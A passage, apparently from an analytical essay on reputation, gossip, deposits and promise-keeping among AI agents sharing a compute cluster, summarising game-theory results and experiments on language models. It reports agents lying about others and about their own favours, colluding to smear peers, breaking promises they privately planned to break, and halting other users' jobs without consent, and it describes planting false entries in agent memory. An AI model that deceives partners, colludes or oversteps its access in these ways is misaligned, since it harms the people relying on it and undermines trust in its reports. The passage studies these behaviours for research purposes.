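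Reporting a breach can also be against the victim's interest. Suppose the hospital, the laboratory and the observatory all trade with each other, and any member that breaks a promise is excluded by the other two for ever. Each relationship is worth 4 to each side in later favours, so a member will do a favour that takes effort worth 6 to avoid losing 8. If the hospital cheats the laboratory, the laboratory has only its relationship with the observatory left, worth 4. Suppose it owes the observatory a favour that takes effort worth 6. If it reports the hospital, the observatory will realise that the laboratory has less to lose and will stop relying on it for such large favours. The laboratory does better to say nothing and break its promise to the observatory.

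Ali and Miller (2016) showed in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that if exclusion is permanent and victims report only when it suits them, no pair can sustain more cooperation than it could without the rest of the community. Forgiveness helps. In the example, if the others will readmit the hospital after a while, the laboratory might still expect favours worth 3 from it. With 7 at stake, the laboratory keeps its promise and can safely tell the truth about the hospital. This counts against the permanent exclusion that Holcombe describes.

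Victims can also stay silent about a breach because they fear retaliation. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers were especially likely to rate a buyer soon after the buyer had rated them, particularly when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers in this way, but that solution does not suit a group whose members take turns giving and receiving favours.

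News of a breach also has to reach the other users. If the laboratory can contact them only through the hospital's agent, the hospital can suppress the complaint. Theorists therefore often require that the remaining members could still reach one another if any one member dropped out of the network.

### Gossip among eight language models

Zhu and colleagues tested public gossip in a game with nine agents, where a favour took 1 from the giver's payoff and added 5 to the receiver's. A run lasted 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so no agent met the same partner twice. Each agent was the giver four times and the receiver four times. The prompt described the game as endless and set the discount factor at 0.99. After each round the receiver chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message about the giver that stayed on a public log. The results are averages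 over five runs for each model.

The table shows the percentage of favours that agents carried out. In the third column of figures, givers could also publish their own account of what they had done. In the last two columns, receivers could send only a 1 or a 0.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Givers also report | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | 1 or 0, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
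| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 22 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 73 | 87 | 100 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 15 | 10 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 71 | 26 | 47 |

Zhu and colleagues class only the first four as reasoning models. None of these did any favours without gossip, but all of them did most favours with it. The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points, so the gap between their scores of 69 and 60 is weak evidence of a real difference.

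The best evidence that reputation caused the change comes from runs with other discount factors. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor, *g*, is at least 0.2. When *g* rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of favours done rose from zero to 80 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning model and from 1 to 97 per cent for o4-mini. GPT-4o Mini did every favour at both values, and 96 per cent of them when it knew which round was last, so fear of exclusion probably had little effect on it.

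Gossip also had uneven effects in the other games. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, buyers' reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent among agents running DeepSeek's reasoning model, but only from 82 to 83 per cent among those running o4-mini. Agents running LLaMA did 94 per cent of favours in the main game but cooperated 17 per cent of the time in a five-agent prisoner's dilemma.

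Some agents spread false gossip without being told to. One running Gemini praised a giver for cooperating when the giver had just refused to help. One running Qwen3 received a favour, then announced that the giver had refused and advised everyone to withhold help from that giver.

Letting givers report on themselves did more harm than the paper's summary suggests. Three of the eight models did far fewer favours than before, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models. LLaMA did 15 per cent of favours and reported truthfully 15 per cent of the time, as it would if it always claimed to have helped. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so others would not know whether to believe its claim or the receiver's complaint. It refused the favour and announced that it had cooperated. The two models that did best in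 this version, DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini, also reported truthfully most often, 100 and 97 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders, which refused every favour, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. One reason may be that an agent falsely accused of refusing a favour knows that its accuser lies and can discount whatever else the accuser writes. But no pair met twice, so the colluders would have had only one meeting for which to praise each other. Two partners who could trade sham favours every day could have built up a much longer record.

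When receivers could send only a 1 or a 0 and nobody had told the agents what the digits meant, the share of favours o4-mini did fell from 98 to 20 per cent. One of its agents reasoned that a signal without an agreed meaning could not bring it a later reward. When the prompt defined 1 as approval, four of the models did 99 or 100 per cent of favours. The other four did worse than with written messages, though for Gemini the difference is well within the margin of error. A rating scale can therefore work about as well as written gossip for some models, if all the agents read it the same way.

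The test conditions were favourable. Names were fixed, each receiver saw exactly what the giver did, and the log was complete. Every giver's prompt also stated that the receiver's message would remain on a permanent record and might affect how others treated it, so the models did not have to discover how reputation works. Newer models have since replaced those in the test. If they reason better, they may respond more reliably to gossip but also lie more convincingly.

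An agent that learns by trial and error, without such a prompt, has a harder task. It gains immediately by refusing a favour and loses only much later, after one agent reports the refusal and others act on the report. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) found in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that several standard training methods failed to learn this connection. Wherever an agent needed to treat partners differently according to their reputations, those methods produced one that treated everyone the same. Another method estimated how the other agents judge each other and traced the effects of each act through those judgements. It reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, among agents whose rules for judging were already settled.

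### When a refusal is a punishment

Reports of who helped and who refused are not enough, because excluding someone also means refusing them. To prove that gossip can work, Zhu and colleagues use a strategy in which agents refuse anyone reported for refusing, and receivers report every refusal. If the observatory refuses the hospital because of the hospital's breach, the hospital truthfully reports the refusal and the observatory loses its good reputation. An observatory patient enough to keep its promises is therefore also patient enough to prefer helping the hospital, so the threat of exclusion is not credible.

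The conclusion still holds if everyone stops helping everyone after the first reported refusal, the harsh rule that the same paper uses for public monitoring. But the strategy does not work as a description of how a group could exclude one member. The experiment did not fully test this either. In one version, the other agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused, but that agent never sent messages, so it could not complain about the others.

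A better rule takes into account the standing of the member who was refused. Lin and colleagues use two well-known rules of this kind. Under "Simple Standing", refusing a member in good standing is bad, refusing one in bad standing is acceptable, and helping anybody is good. "Stern Judging" is the same except that helping a member in bad standing is also bad. Both rules allow the observatory to refuse the hospital and keep its good standing, provided everyone agrees that the hospital was in bad standing.

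### One misread act

Early theories of reputation assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each member. Lin and colleagues list later studies that drop this assumption and allow for private mistakes by observers, including one by Hilbe and colleagues from 2018 and two from 2023.

A single mistake can do a lot of damage. Suppose the cluster's four users can all see each other's acts, and each keeps its own list of who is in good standing. At first, they are all in good standing with each other. On Monday the hospital helps the insurer, but the observatory's agent misreads the entry and records a refusal.

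| Day | What happens | Who the observatory thinks is bad | Who the others think is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The hospital helps the insurer, and the observatory misreads it | Hospital | Nobody |
| Tuesday | The observatory refuses the hospital | Hospital | Observatory |
| Wednesday | The laboratory refuses the observatory | Hospital, laboratory | Observatory |
| Thursday | The insurer refuses the observatory | Hospital, laboratory, insurer | Observatory |

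Everyone has followed the rule. The observatory believes it punished a defaulter on Tuesday and has suffered for it since, while the other three believe it refused a reliable partner for no reason.

What happens next depends on the rule. Suppose the hospital helps the laboratory on Friday. Under Simple Standing, helping anybody is good, so the observatory restores its opinion of the hospital. It will help the hospital the next time it can, and the others will then restore their opinion of the observatory. Under Stern Judging, the observatory sees one bad member helping another, so its opinion of the hospital stays low. It takes every favour among the other three as further proof of bad character and never helps any of them. The split is then permanent unless somebody makes another mistake or the four compare notes.

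If all four had made the same mistake on Monday, the harm would have been much smaller. The observatory's refusal on Tuesday would have looked justified to everyone but the hospital, and the hospital could have recovered its standing by doing its next favour for a member in good standing. A group may therefore do better with one shared verdict that is sometimes wrong than with several private opinions that are each right more often. Agents may be especially prone to disagree, because two models, or two instances of the same model with different instructions, can interpret the same written complaint differently.

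### What an agent remembers

A new instance of an agent depends on stored records, so a breach goes unpunished once its record disappears. We can work out how long records need to last.

Suppose that at the start of each later round there is a chance *f* that the group has lost its record of a breach. If it has, the breaker rejoins as next in line to receive. While the breaker is excluded, its prospects are worth *X* = *fV* + (1 − *f*)*gX*. Keeping a promise is worthwhile if *c* ≤ *gp*(*V* − *X*), where *p* is now the chance that others see the breach, link it to the right name and act on it.

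In the earlier case, where *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a fairly short memory is enough if every breach comes to light (*p* = 1). The patient agent (*g* = 0.9) then keeps its promise as long as *f* is below about 0.47, which means records must last a little over two rounds on average. The impatient agent (*g* = 0.5) needs *f* to be no more than 0.25, or an average of four rounds. If each of the other three steps succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, *p* falls to about 0.22. The patient agent then needs records that last about ten rounds, and the impatient one breaks its promise however long they last.

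The debtor's agent may also forget what it owes. During a long task, the software may replace older parts of the agent's context with a summary. "The hospital owes the laboratory a data check by Friday, in return for 200 hours" could become "the hospital and the laboratory shared resources on Monday", which leaves out who owes what and when. If each summary preserves a given debt 95 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of debts survive twenty summaries. When a debt is lost, the hospital's agent would break its promise without deciding to. A penalty cannot deter an unintended breach, but it would give the hospital a reason to store debts outside the summary.

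Zhu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving each agent its whole history and the whole public log. But when they removed the notes in which agents reflected on earlier rounds, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped doing favours altogether, while the other six models did at least 97 per cent of them. Gemini had done only 60 per cent with its notes, so an agent's own notes can make its behaviour worse as well as better.

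A log that every agent reads in full would become too long in a large group. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing it separately and retrieving only the messages about the current partner. This would save space but could hide evidence about the agents who wrote those messages. If the insurer has accused the observatory, the laboratory needs to know how many of the insurer's earlier accusations were false, and that information is in the records about other agents.

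Stored records can also be altered. The hospital controls its own agent's files and could delete its debt or enter a false one owed by the laboratory. An outsider may also be able to introduce a false entry if the agent saves notes on the documents and messages it reads, because the agent could record a false statement as fact. A later instance would have no memory of its own to check the note against. Until someone corrects it, a false entry has the same force each time an instance reads it, whereas a lie that a person hears once may fade.

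The software could protect its record of debts by keeping it in a separate table that the model cannot freely rewrite, noting the source and date of every entry, and adding corrections without deleting the original. Both sides could also digitally sign the IOU and keep a copy. If either side altered the terms, the other's copy would expose the change, and a new instance of the model could check the signatures instead of trusting its predecessor's notes.

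### Where to keep the record

The laboratory could keep its own ledger of who owes it what. All users could write to a shared log, or a third party, such as the cluster's operator, could keep the record and decide disputes.

| | Private ledger | Shared log | Third party's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the hospital after a breach | The laboratory | Anyone who reads the complaint and believes it | Anyone who trusts the third party |
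| If the laboratory's memory is wiped | The debt is lost unless there is a copy | The debt remains | The debt remains |
| Who can falsify it | The laboratory, or anyone who can alter its files | Any member can add a false report | The third party, or anyone who deceives it |
| If the two sides disagree | Each keeps its own balance | Readers may form different opinions | There is one verdict, right or wrong |
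| Who learns about the trade | The two partners | Every member | The third party |

A private ledger suits partners who trade often, and strangers' lies do not affect it. Partners who trade only once a year need a shared log or a third party, so they must either risk false reports or depend on whoever runs the record.

Signed IOUs would improve all three. If the laboratory posts the hospital's signed promise, other users can see that the debt existed, which Boyd could not have shown his colleagues after a private deal with Archer. Proving delivery is harder. If the laboratory has to sign a receipt, it can withhold its signature after a good data check and claim that the hospital still owes the favour. If the hospital's own statement is enough, its agent can leave the file unopened and report that it found no errors. A third party could settle the matter only by checking the data, which would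 take about as much work as the original favour.

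## Whether language-model agents act on reputations

Even an accurate and lasting record deters a breach only if agents treat partners according to their records and expect to be treated the same way. Most models in the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues behaved as if they did both, but other experiments have had less encouraging results.

### Six models and four games

*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but self-interested players who meet only once should defect. Each prompt told the model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

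The prisoner's dilemma was one of the four games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. If not, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

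| Game | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff for a lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | 3 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | 6 |
| Public goods | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 |
| Trust | 10 each | 4 each | 20 |

The benchmark compared one-off play with four mechanisms. Repetition kept the same players together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Reputation kept that chance but changed partners at random and showed each player what its current partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on. Mediation let players have a third party act for them, and contracts let them agree on payments that depended on what each did.

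The next table shows what percentage of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. Zero is what they would earn if everyone defected, and 100 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 33 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 32 |
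| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 10 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 47 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 71 | 88 | 78 | 80 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Reputation improved on that in three of the games and made no difference in the traveller's dilemma, but it always did worse than repetition. Each combination of models played only three times, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

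The models could evidently read a record when they had no temptation to exploit a partner. *CoopEval* also included the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for a player whose partner cooperates. The average payoff in that game rose from 3.7 out of 5 with no mechanism to 4.9 or more with either kind of record, slightly above the 4.8 with repeated play.

The benchmark also simulated evolutionary selection, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With no mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, and the average gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent. Under repetition, the gain rose from 59 to 99 per cent. A model that exploits a fixed partner soon loses that partner's cooperation, so it earns less than models that cooperate with each other. Under mediation and contract, the gain reached 100 per cent. The simulation did not cover reputation, because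 it needs a payoff for each pairing of models and the reputation games did not provide one. Selection might raise the gain under reputation too, but these results do not show whether it would.

### Why a good record earned so little

One defector does less damage when partners are fixed. Two cooperative models that keep meeting can ignore what happens elsewhere, but when partners change, every cooperative model sooner or later meets a defector. If it then refuses to cooperate, its next partner may see only the refusal. *CoopEval* suggests that a few defectors may have reduced cooperation across the whole group in this way. Another language model classified the reasons the players gave for their decisions. Under reputation, 58 per cent of decisions mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions. Reciprocity came up occasionally under repetition but not under reputation.

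The models achieved less with the fuller record, even though it allows a player to distinguish a justified refusal from an unprovoked one, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. Most of the difference comes from the trust game. When the researchers reran the prisoner's dilemma with four other settings for the length of the record and the chance of another round, the fuller record did slightly better in two. These results suggest that the extra information did not help, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

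The models punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. If this reflects a preference for strangers, it is the reverse of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe, and an agent with a good record would gain by changing its name. A simpler explanation is timing. All the players seem to have started together, so only the opening round would have had partners without a history. By the later rounds the models had met defectors and may have become wary of everyone.

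In either case, punishing defectors is not enough if cooperators fare little better. In the favour game from earlier, a favour costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver. Suppose partners look only at an agent's last act, and that helping rather than refusing raises its chance of receiving help in the next round by *G*. Helping then costs *c* now and brings *gGb* on average, so it pays if

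*G* ≥ *c*/(*gb*).

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a good record is worth protecting only if it raises the chance of help by at least 37 percentage points for the patient agent (*g* = 0.9) and 67 for the impatient one (*g* = 0.5). If agents refuse nearly everyone, *G* is close to zero, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to protect its reputation.

Another result seems to be even stronger evidence against deterrence, though the way the researchers averaged the payoffs may explain some of it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent reduced the average gain from 54 to 32 per cent. Agents that feared exclusion should have cooperated more when more rounds were likely. But the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so the opening round makes up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of another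 round is 70 per cent, and about 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation starts high and then declines, the score will be lower when more rounds are likely, even if the models behave identically.

### Partners with a ready-made score

*SODE* measured more directly how a partner's reputation affects a model's choice. It tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, three of them reasoning models. In each trial, a model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger and saw the stranger's public score, between −5 and 5, and a short history consistent with that score. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the other two models, the difference was 37 points.

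The experiment also tested whether the models cooperated more when their own reputations were at stake. In half of the prompts, the models were told that their choice would be recorded for future opponents to see, and in the other half that it was anonymous. Being told that the choice would be recorded raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and by 4 among the others. Both effects were much smaller than the effect of a partner's reputation.

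The risk of exclusion cannot explain why the agents favoured well-regarded strangers in the anonymous trials, since a single unrecorded round has no consequences. They may have learned from human writing to treat good people well. But when their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. They may have been exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

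The models may neglect the future partly because of how they are prompted. In another part of *SODE*, models played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative, and the reasoning models often calculated only the current round's payoff. The researchers then added a reminder to the prompt that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's rates of cooperation with generous and exploitative programs then grew from 53 to 80 points, but an ordinary chat model did not improve. The programs were fixed partners, so this does not show that a reminder would make a model protect its reputation among strangers.

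### Models as judges of reputation

If agents keep the record themselves, they also have to judge each other's conduct. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge conduct in a three-player public goods game. They had first worked out which rules for judging and acting keep cooperation stable in such a game. Under each of the 128 most robust combinations of these rules, a player in good standing should contribute when both others are in good standing and withhold when exactly one is not.

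Each model judged every situation 50 times. When the prompt gave only the rules of the game and the players' reputations, both models nearly always approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whoever the other players were. When the prompt also explained that withholding can be a justified punishment, they approved of it more often, mainly when both other players had bad reputations. When exactly one had a bad reputation, they approved of withholding in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect a group from free riders.

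These judgements are lenient towards free riders but harsh on anyone who punishes them. If such a model kept the cluster's record, it would mark down the observatory for refusing the hospital a favour after the hospital's breach. Both Simple Standing and Stern Judging avoid this mistake. The three-player game may exaggerate the problem, though, because withholding from a common pool also hurts the innocent third player, which gives a judge some reason to object. Refusing a favour to one agent need not hurt anyone else.

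Leniency can also help. With 12 of the 128 combinations, a group can get stuck with nearly everyone having a bad reputation, because players with bad reputations have too few chances to redeem themselves. This happens when judges mistake good conduct for bad much more often than the reverse. An occasional undeserved good mark helps the group recover.

### Why the results differ

*SODE* found that models favour partners with good reputations, while *CoopEval* found that reputation produced little cooperation. The same agents could produce both results. Suppose each agent helps 70 per cent of the partners that helped last time and 10 per cent of those that refused, a larger difference than the one in *SODE*. If 60 per cent of the agents help in the first round, then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10, or 46 per cent, help in the second. The figure falls to about 38 per cent in the third round and eventually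 settles at 25 per cent. An experimenter who assigned the reputations would therefore find that agents strongly favour helpful partners, even though the same agents would refuse most favours from the second round on if their reputations came from their own play.

The difference between the games therefore explains much of the disagreement between these two studies. It does not explain why the agents of Zhu and colleagues did so much better, since they also faced the consequences of the reputations they created. Differences between models are unlikely to be the main reason, because the models in both studies were broadly similar in ability, and even GPT-4o Mini did nearly every favour when there was gossip.

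How the record was presented is a more plausible explanation. Zhu and colleagues' agents read praise or criticism in words, and the models in *SODE* saw a score. The models in *CoopEval* saw a list of actions with labels such as A0, and had to work out who had behaved badly. Several of Zhu and colleagues' models also did far worse when the messages were digits with no agreed meaning.

The mix of models may matter too. Zhu and colleagues formed each group from copies of one model, which are likely to read a record in the same way, whereas *CoopEval* put different models together. According to *CoopEval*, an early experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language models played a favour game, also matched each model only with copies of itself. None of these studies varied the form of the record and the mix of models separately, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

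### How often models break their word

Most of these experiments involved no promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied explicit promises with nine models and six games, each played once in groups of three to five. In the diner's dilemma, for example, the diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. The researchers gave each model an announcement it had supposedly made, such as a promise to order the cheap dish, and then let it choose. On average, the models departed from these announcements 56.6 per cent of the time.

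We can compare this figure with the rate for an agent that ignores its announcement. The researchers worked through every possible announcement, so such an agent would break its word half of the time in a game with two options and five-sixths of the time in a game with six. Three of the games had two options and three had six, so its average would be 67 per cent. GPT-5-mini broke its word 66.7 per cent of the time in groups of every size, so its announcements may not have influenced it. Most of the other models' announcements seem to have influenced them a little. Qwen3-30B broke its word only 29 per cent of the time, but it may have just repeated the action named in its prompt.

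Many of these breaches would not matter to a trading partner. Some of the announced plans were foolish, such as going to a bar that the others had already said they would crowd. Models broke their word 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense, as in a broken vote trade. In most cases the models' written reasoning gave no sign that they recognised they were breaking a promise. An agent that does not notice a breach is unlikely to consider how it might harm the agent later.

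A later experiment let the models make their own promises over repeated rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. All the agents then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated how far they trusted each other. Agents kept the same names throughout, and their ratings went into the next round's prompt, so a broken promise was public and could count against an agent in later rounds.

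Even so, groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their word 97 per cent of the time in the diner's dilemma and did not improve over the ten rounds. Claude's agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. In the public goods game, both models' agents broke their word almost every time at first, but this fell to 10 per cent or less. Claude's agents never broke their word in a game where players gained by coordinating, because everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made. In the games with the most breaches, agents had privately planned more than 90 per cent of them. However, the prompt had asked each agent both what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

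Agents sometimes became more honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2, the same as if everyone defected. Similarly, a legislator who never promises a vote has a perfect record of keeping promises but is no use to anyone who wants to trade votes.

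Llama fared badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the others earned 2.62. These scores would be expected if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama could see that the others were not keeping their word. Llama failed to act on this record, but it could not punish one diner alone because everyone shared the bill, whereas Boyd could refuse to trade with Archer and still trade with everyone else.

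There is less evidence about longer and more realistic dealings. According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate in a game of conquest, little research has examined how language models use non-binding talk over long periods.

One setting in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) closely resembles the shared cluster, although the paper did not test promises. Agents for 4 to 16 researchers had to divide an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had a separate agent, a group running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent when one agent served everybody.

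In another setting, agents edited a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. Other agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but it reached that agent's context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The final order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request had arrived in time, and 19 to 36 per cent when it had not. An agent could similarly break a promise because it acted before reading the reminder, and fear of exclusion would not prevent that. In more than half of the group runs with the two Claude models, an agent made a claim about somebody that its information did not support, which is worrying if victims are supposed to report breaches.

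### Honesty without fear of exclusion

Developers train their models to be honest and helpful, so an agent might keep a promise even when it would face no penalty for breaking it. An agent's record during a long relationship cannot show whether it keeps its word because of this training or to protect its reputation, since it would do so in either case. Once the threat of exclusion disappears, an agent that was protecting its reputation should become more likely to break promises, while one that was acting on its training should continue to keep them.

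| What changes | If fear of exclusion is the reason | If training is the reason | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that this is the last round | It breaks its promise | It keeps its promise | Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models mostly refused favours in games of known length, but GPT-4o Mini did 96 per cent of them |
| Nobody will learn what it did | It breaks its promise | It keeps its promise | *SODE*'s models cooperated 12 or 4 points less |
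| Another round becomes less likely | It breaks more promises | Little changes | Cooperation fell in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but not in *CoopEval* |
| A one-off game follows a promise instead of no promise | The promise makes no difference | The promise makes the action more likely | Announcements seem to have had a little influence on most of Shi and colleagues' models |

Most of these results concern cooperation in general, not promises. A better experiment would have two groups of agents play a round they know is the last, with the same payoffs, after only one group has promised to cooperate. If the agents that promised cooperate more often, fear of exclusion cannot explain the difference. Neither experiment by Shi and colleagues included agents that had made no announcement, and the prompts in the ten-round games did not identify the last round.

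The existing evidence does not fit either explanation well. If Claude's agents had a firm habit of honesty, they should have kept their word from the start, yet they all broke it in the first round of the diner's dilemma. Fear of a bad reputation should have made GPT-5.2 more honest as its record grew worse, but it did not. The behaviour of Paliskara and colleagues' agents does suggest that training matters. With the same shared budget and the same tools, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.6 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Because the incentives were the same, the difference must come from the models, though training may have affected how much initiative they take as well as how scrupulous they are.

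Most of the prompts in these games instructed the models to maximise their own payoff, and a model may treat that as permission to bluff, as a person would in poker. The hospital's instructions to its agent would probably be quite different, so the breach rates in these games are a poor guide to how often the agent would cheat the laboratory.

If training does produce agents that keep their word, they would keep it in private, in the last round and under a new name, where reputation fails. But the hospital could still forbid its agent to deliver, or replace it with a less scrupulous one. The laboratory would also find it hard to tell whether an agent was honest or kept its promises only out of fear of exclusion, because both kinds can have the same perfect record until the week before the cluster closes.

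## Enforcing exchanges without relying on reputation

The laboratory does not need to know whether the hospital's agent is honest if it can arrange the trade so that the agent does better by keeping its promise. The trade is still 200 hours of processor time on Monday for a data check on Friday, and each favour is worth 10 to the side that receives it and is a loss of 3 to the side that provides it. Several arrangements could protect the laboratory even if it never dealt with the hospital again, but most of them work only if somebody can find out whether the agent checked the data.

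### Trading in small steps

The laboratory could lend the hours a few at a time. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) shows how to split an exchange so that at each step both sides gain more by continuing than by leaving with what they have. Suppose that in each of ten rounds the laboratory lends 20 hours and the hospital's agent then checks a tenth of the data. Each side values what it receives in a round at 1 and what it gives at 0.3. After the first loan, the hospital could save 0.3 by leaving, but it would lose a net gain of 0.7 in each of the nine remaining rounds. After the ninth loan, it would still lose 0.7 by leaving.

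After the tenth loan the hospital has nothing left to lose, so it skips the last check. The laboratory foresees this and keeps the last 20 hours, which makes the ninth round the last. By backward induction, the same reasoning rules out every earlier round, so the trade never starts. The trade works only if the hospital has some other reason to finish, such as a deposit or the prospect of later trades. That reason has to be worth just over 0.3 to the hospital with instalments, and just over 3 without them.

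The laboratory also has to inspect each tenth of the hospital's work before it lends more hours. If the laboratory cannot tell a real check from an invented one, the hospital can collect all 200 hours in return for ten empty reports. Many favours also cannot be split into useful parts. A forecast may be useless after 180 of its 200 hours, and the hospital may need all the hours on Monday, before the survey data exist. Sandholm and Lesser give a fast method for finding a safe sequence when the parts are independent, but the search becomes far harder when the value of one part depends on the others.

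### Exchanging both favours at once

Nobody has to go first if both favours change hands together, as they do in an omnibus bill. Over a network, this usually requires a third party. In an example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two strangers want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment, so a third party collects both digital identity cards and then forwards them. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for swapping digital signatures in which the third party acts only if one side cheats or its computer crashes.

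This does not suit an IOU, because the hospital needs the hours on Monday and its agent will not have time to check the data until Friday. A third party could also confirm that a report had arrived, but not that anyone had read the data. The two agents can exchange the 200 hours for a signed IOU on Monday, but the laboratory would still be waiting for the data to be checked.

### Posting a deposit

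Before it receives the hours, the hospital could place a deposit *D* with the cluster's operator, who returns it after Friday unless the laboratory proves a breach. Let *p* now be the chance that the laboratory can prove one. Skipping the check saves the hospital 3 and costs it *pD* on average, so the deposit deters a breach only if

*pD* > 3.

| Chance of proving a breach | The deposit must exceed |
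|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 0% | No deposit is large enough |

The laboratory can inspect less often if it requires a larger deposit. If it repeats one check in five, chosen at random, and each repeat costs 3, it spends an average of 0.6 per trade and needs a deposit above 15.

A deposit works even if the hospital changes its name, wipes its agent's memory or leaves the cluster on Saturday, because the operator already has the money. It also works in the last round, when exclusion is no longer a threat. So a deposit can replace a lasting identity, a shared memory and a long future, but it still depends on observation, because when *p* is zero the hospital gets its money back whatever it does.

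If the operator wrongly keeps an honest hospital's deposit with probability *e*, the deposit must be larger, because the condition becomes (*p* − *e*)*D* > 3. When *p* is 10 per cent and *e* is 8 per cent, *D* has to exceed 150. An honest hospital would then lose more than 12 per trade on average and gain only 7, so it would refuse to trade. In the worst case, the operator believes every complaint and pays the forfeited deposit to the laboratory. The laboratory then gains by complaining even after a good check, so *p* equals *e* and no deposit works as a deterrent.

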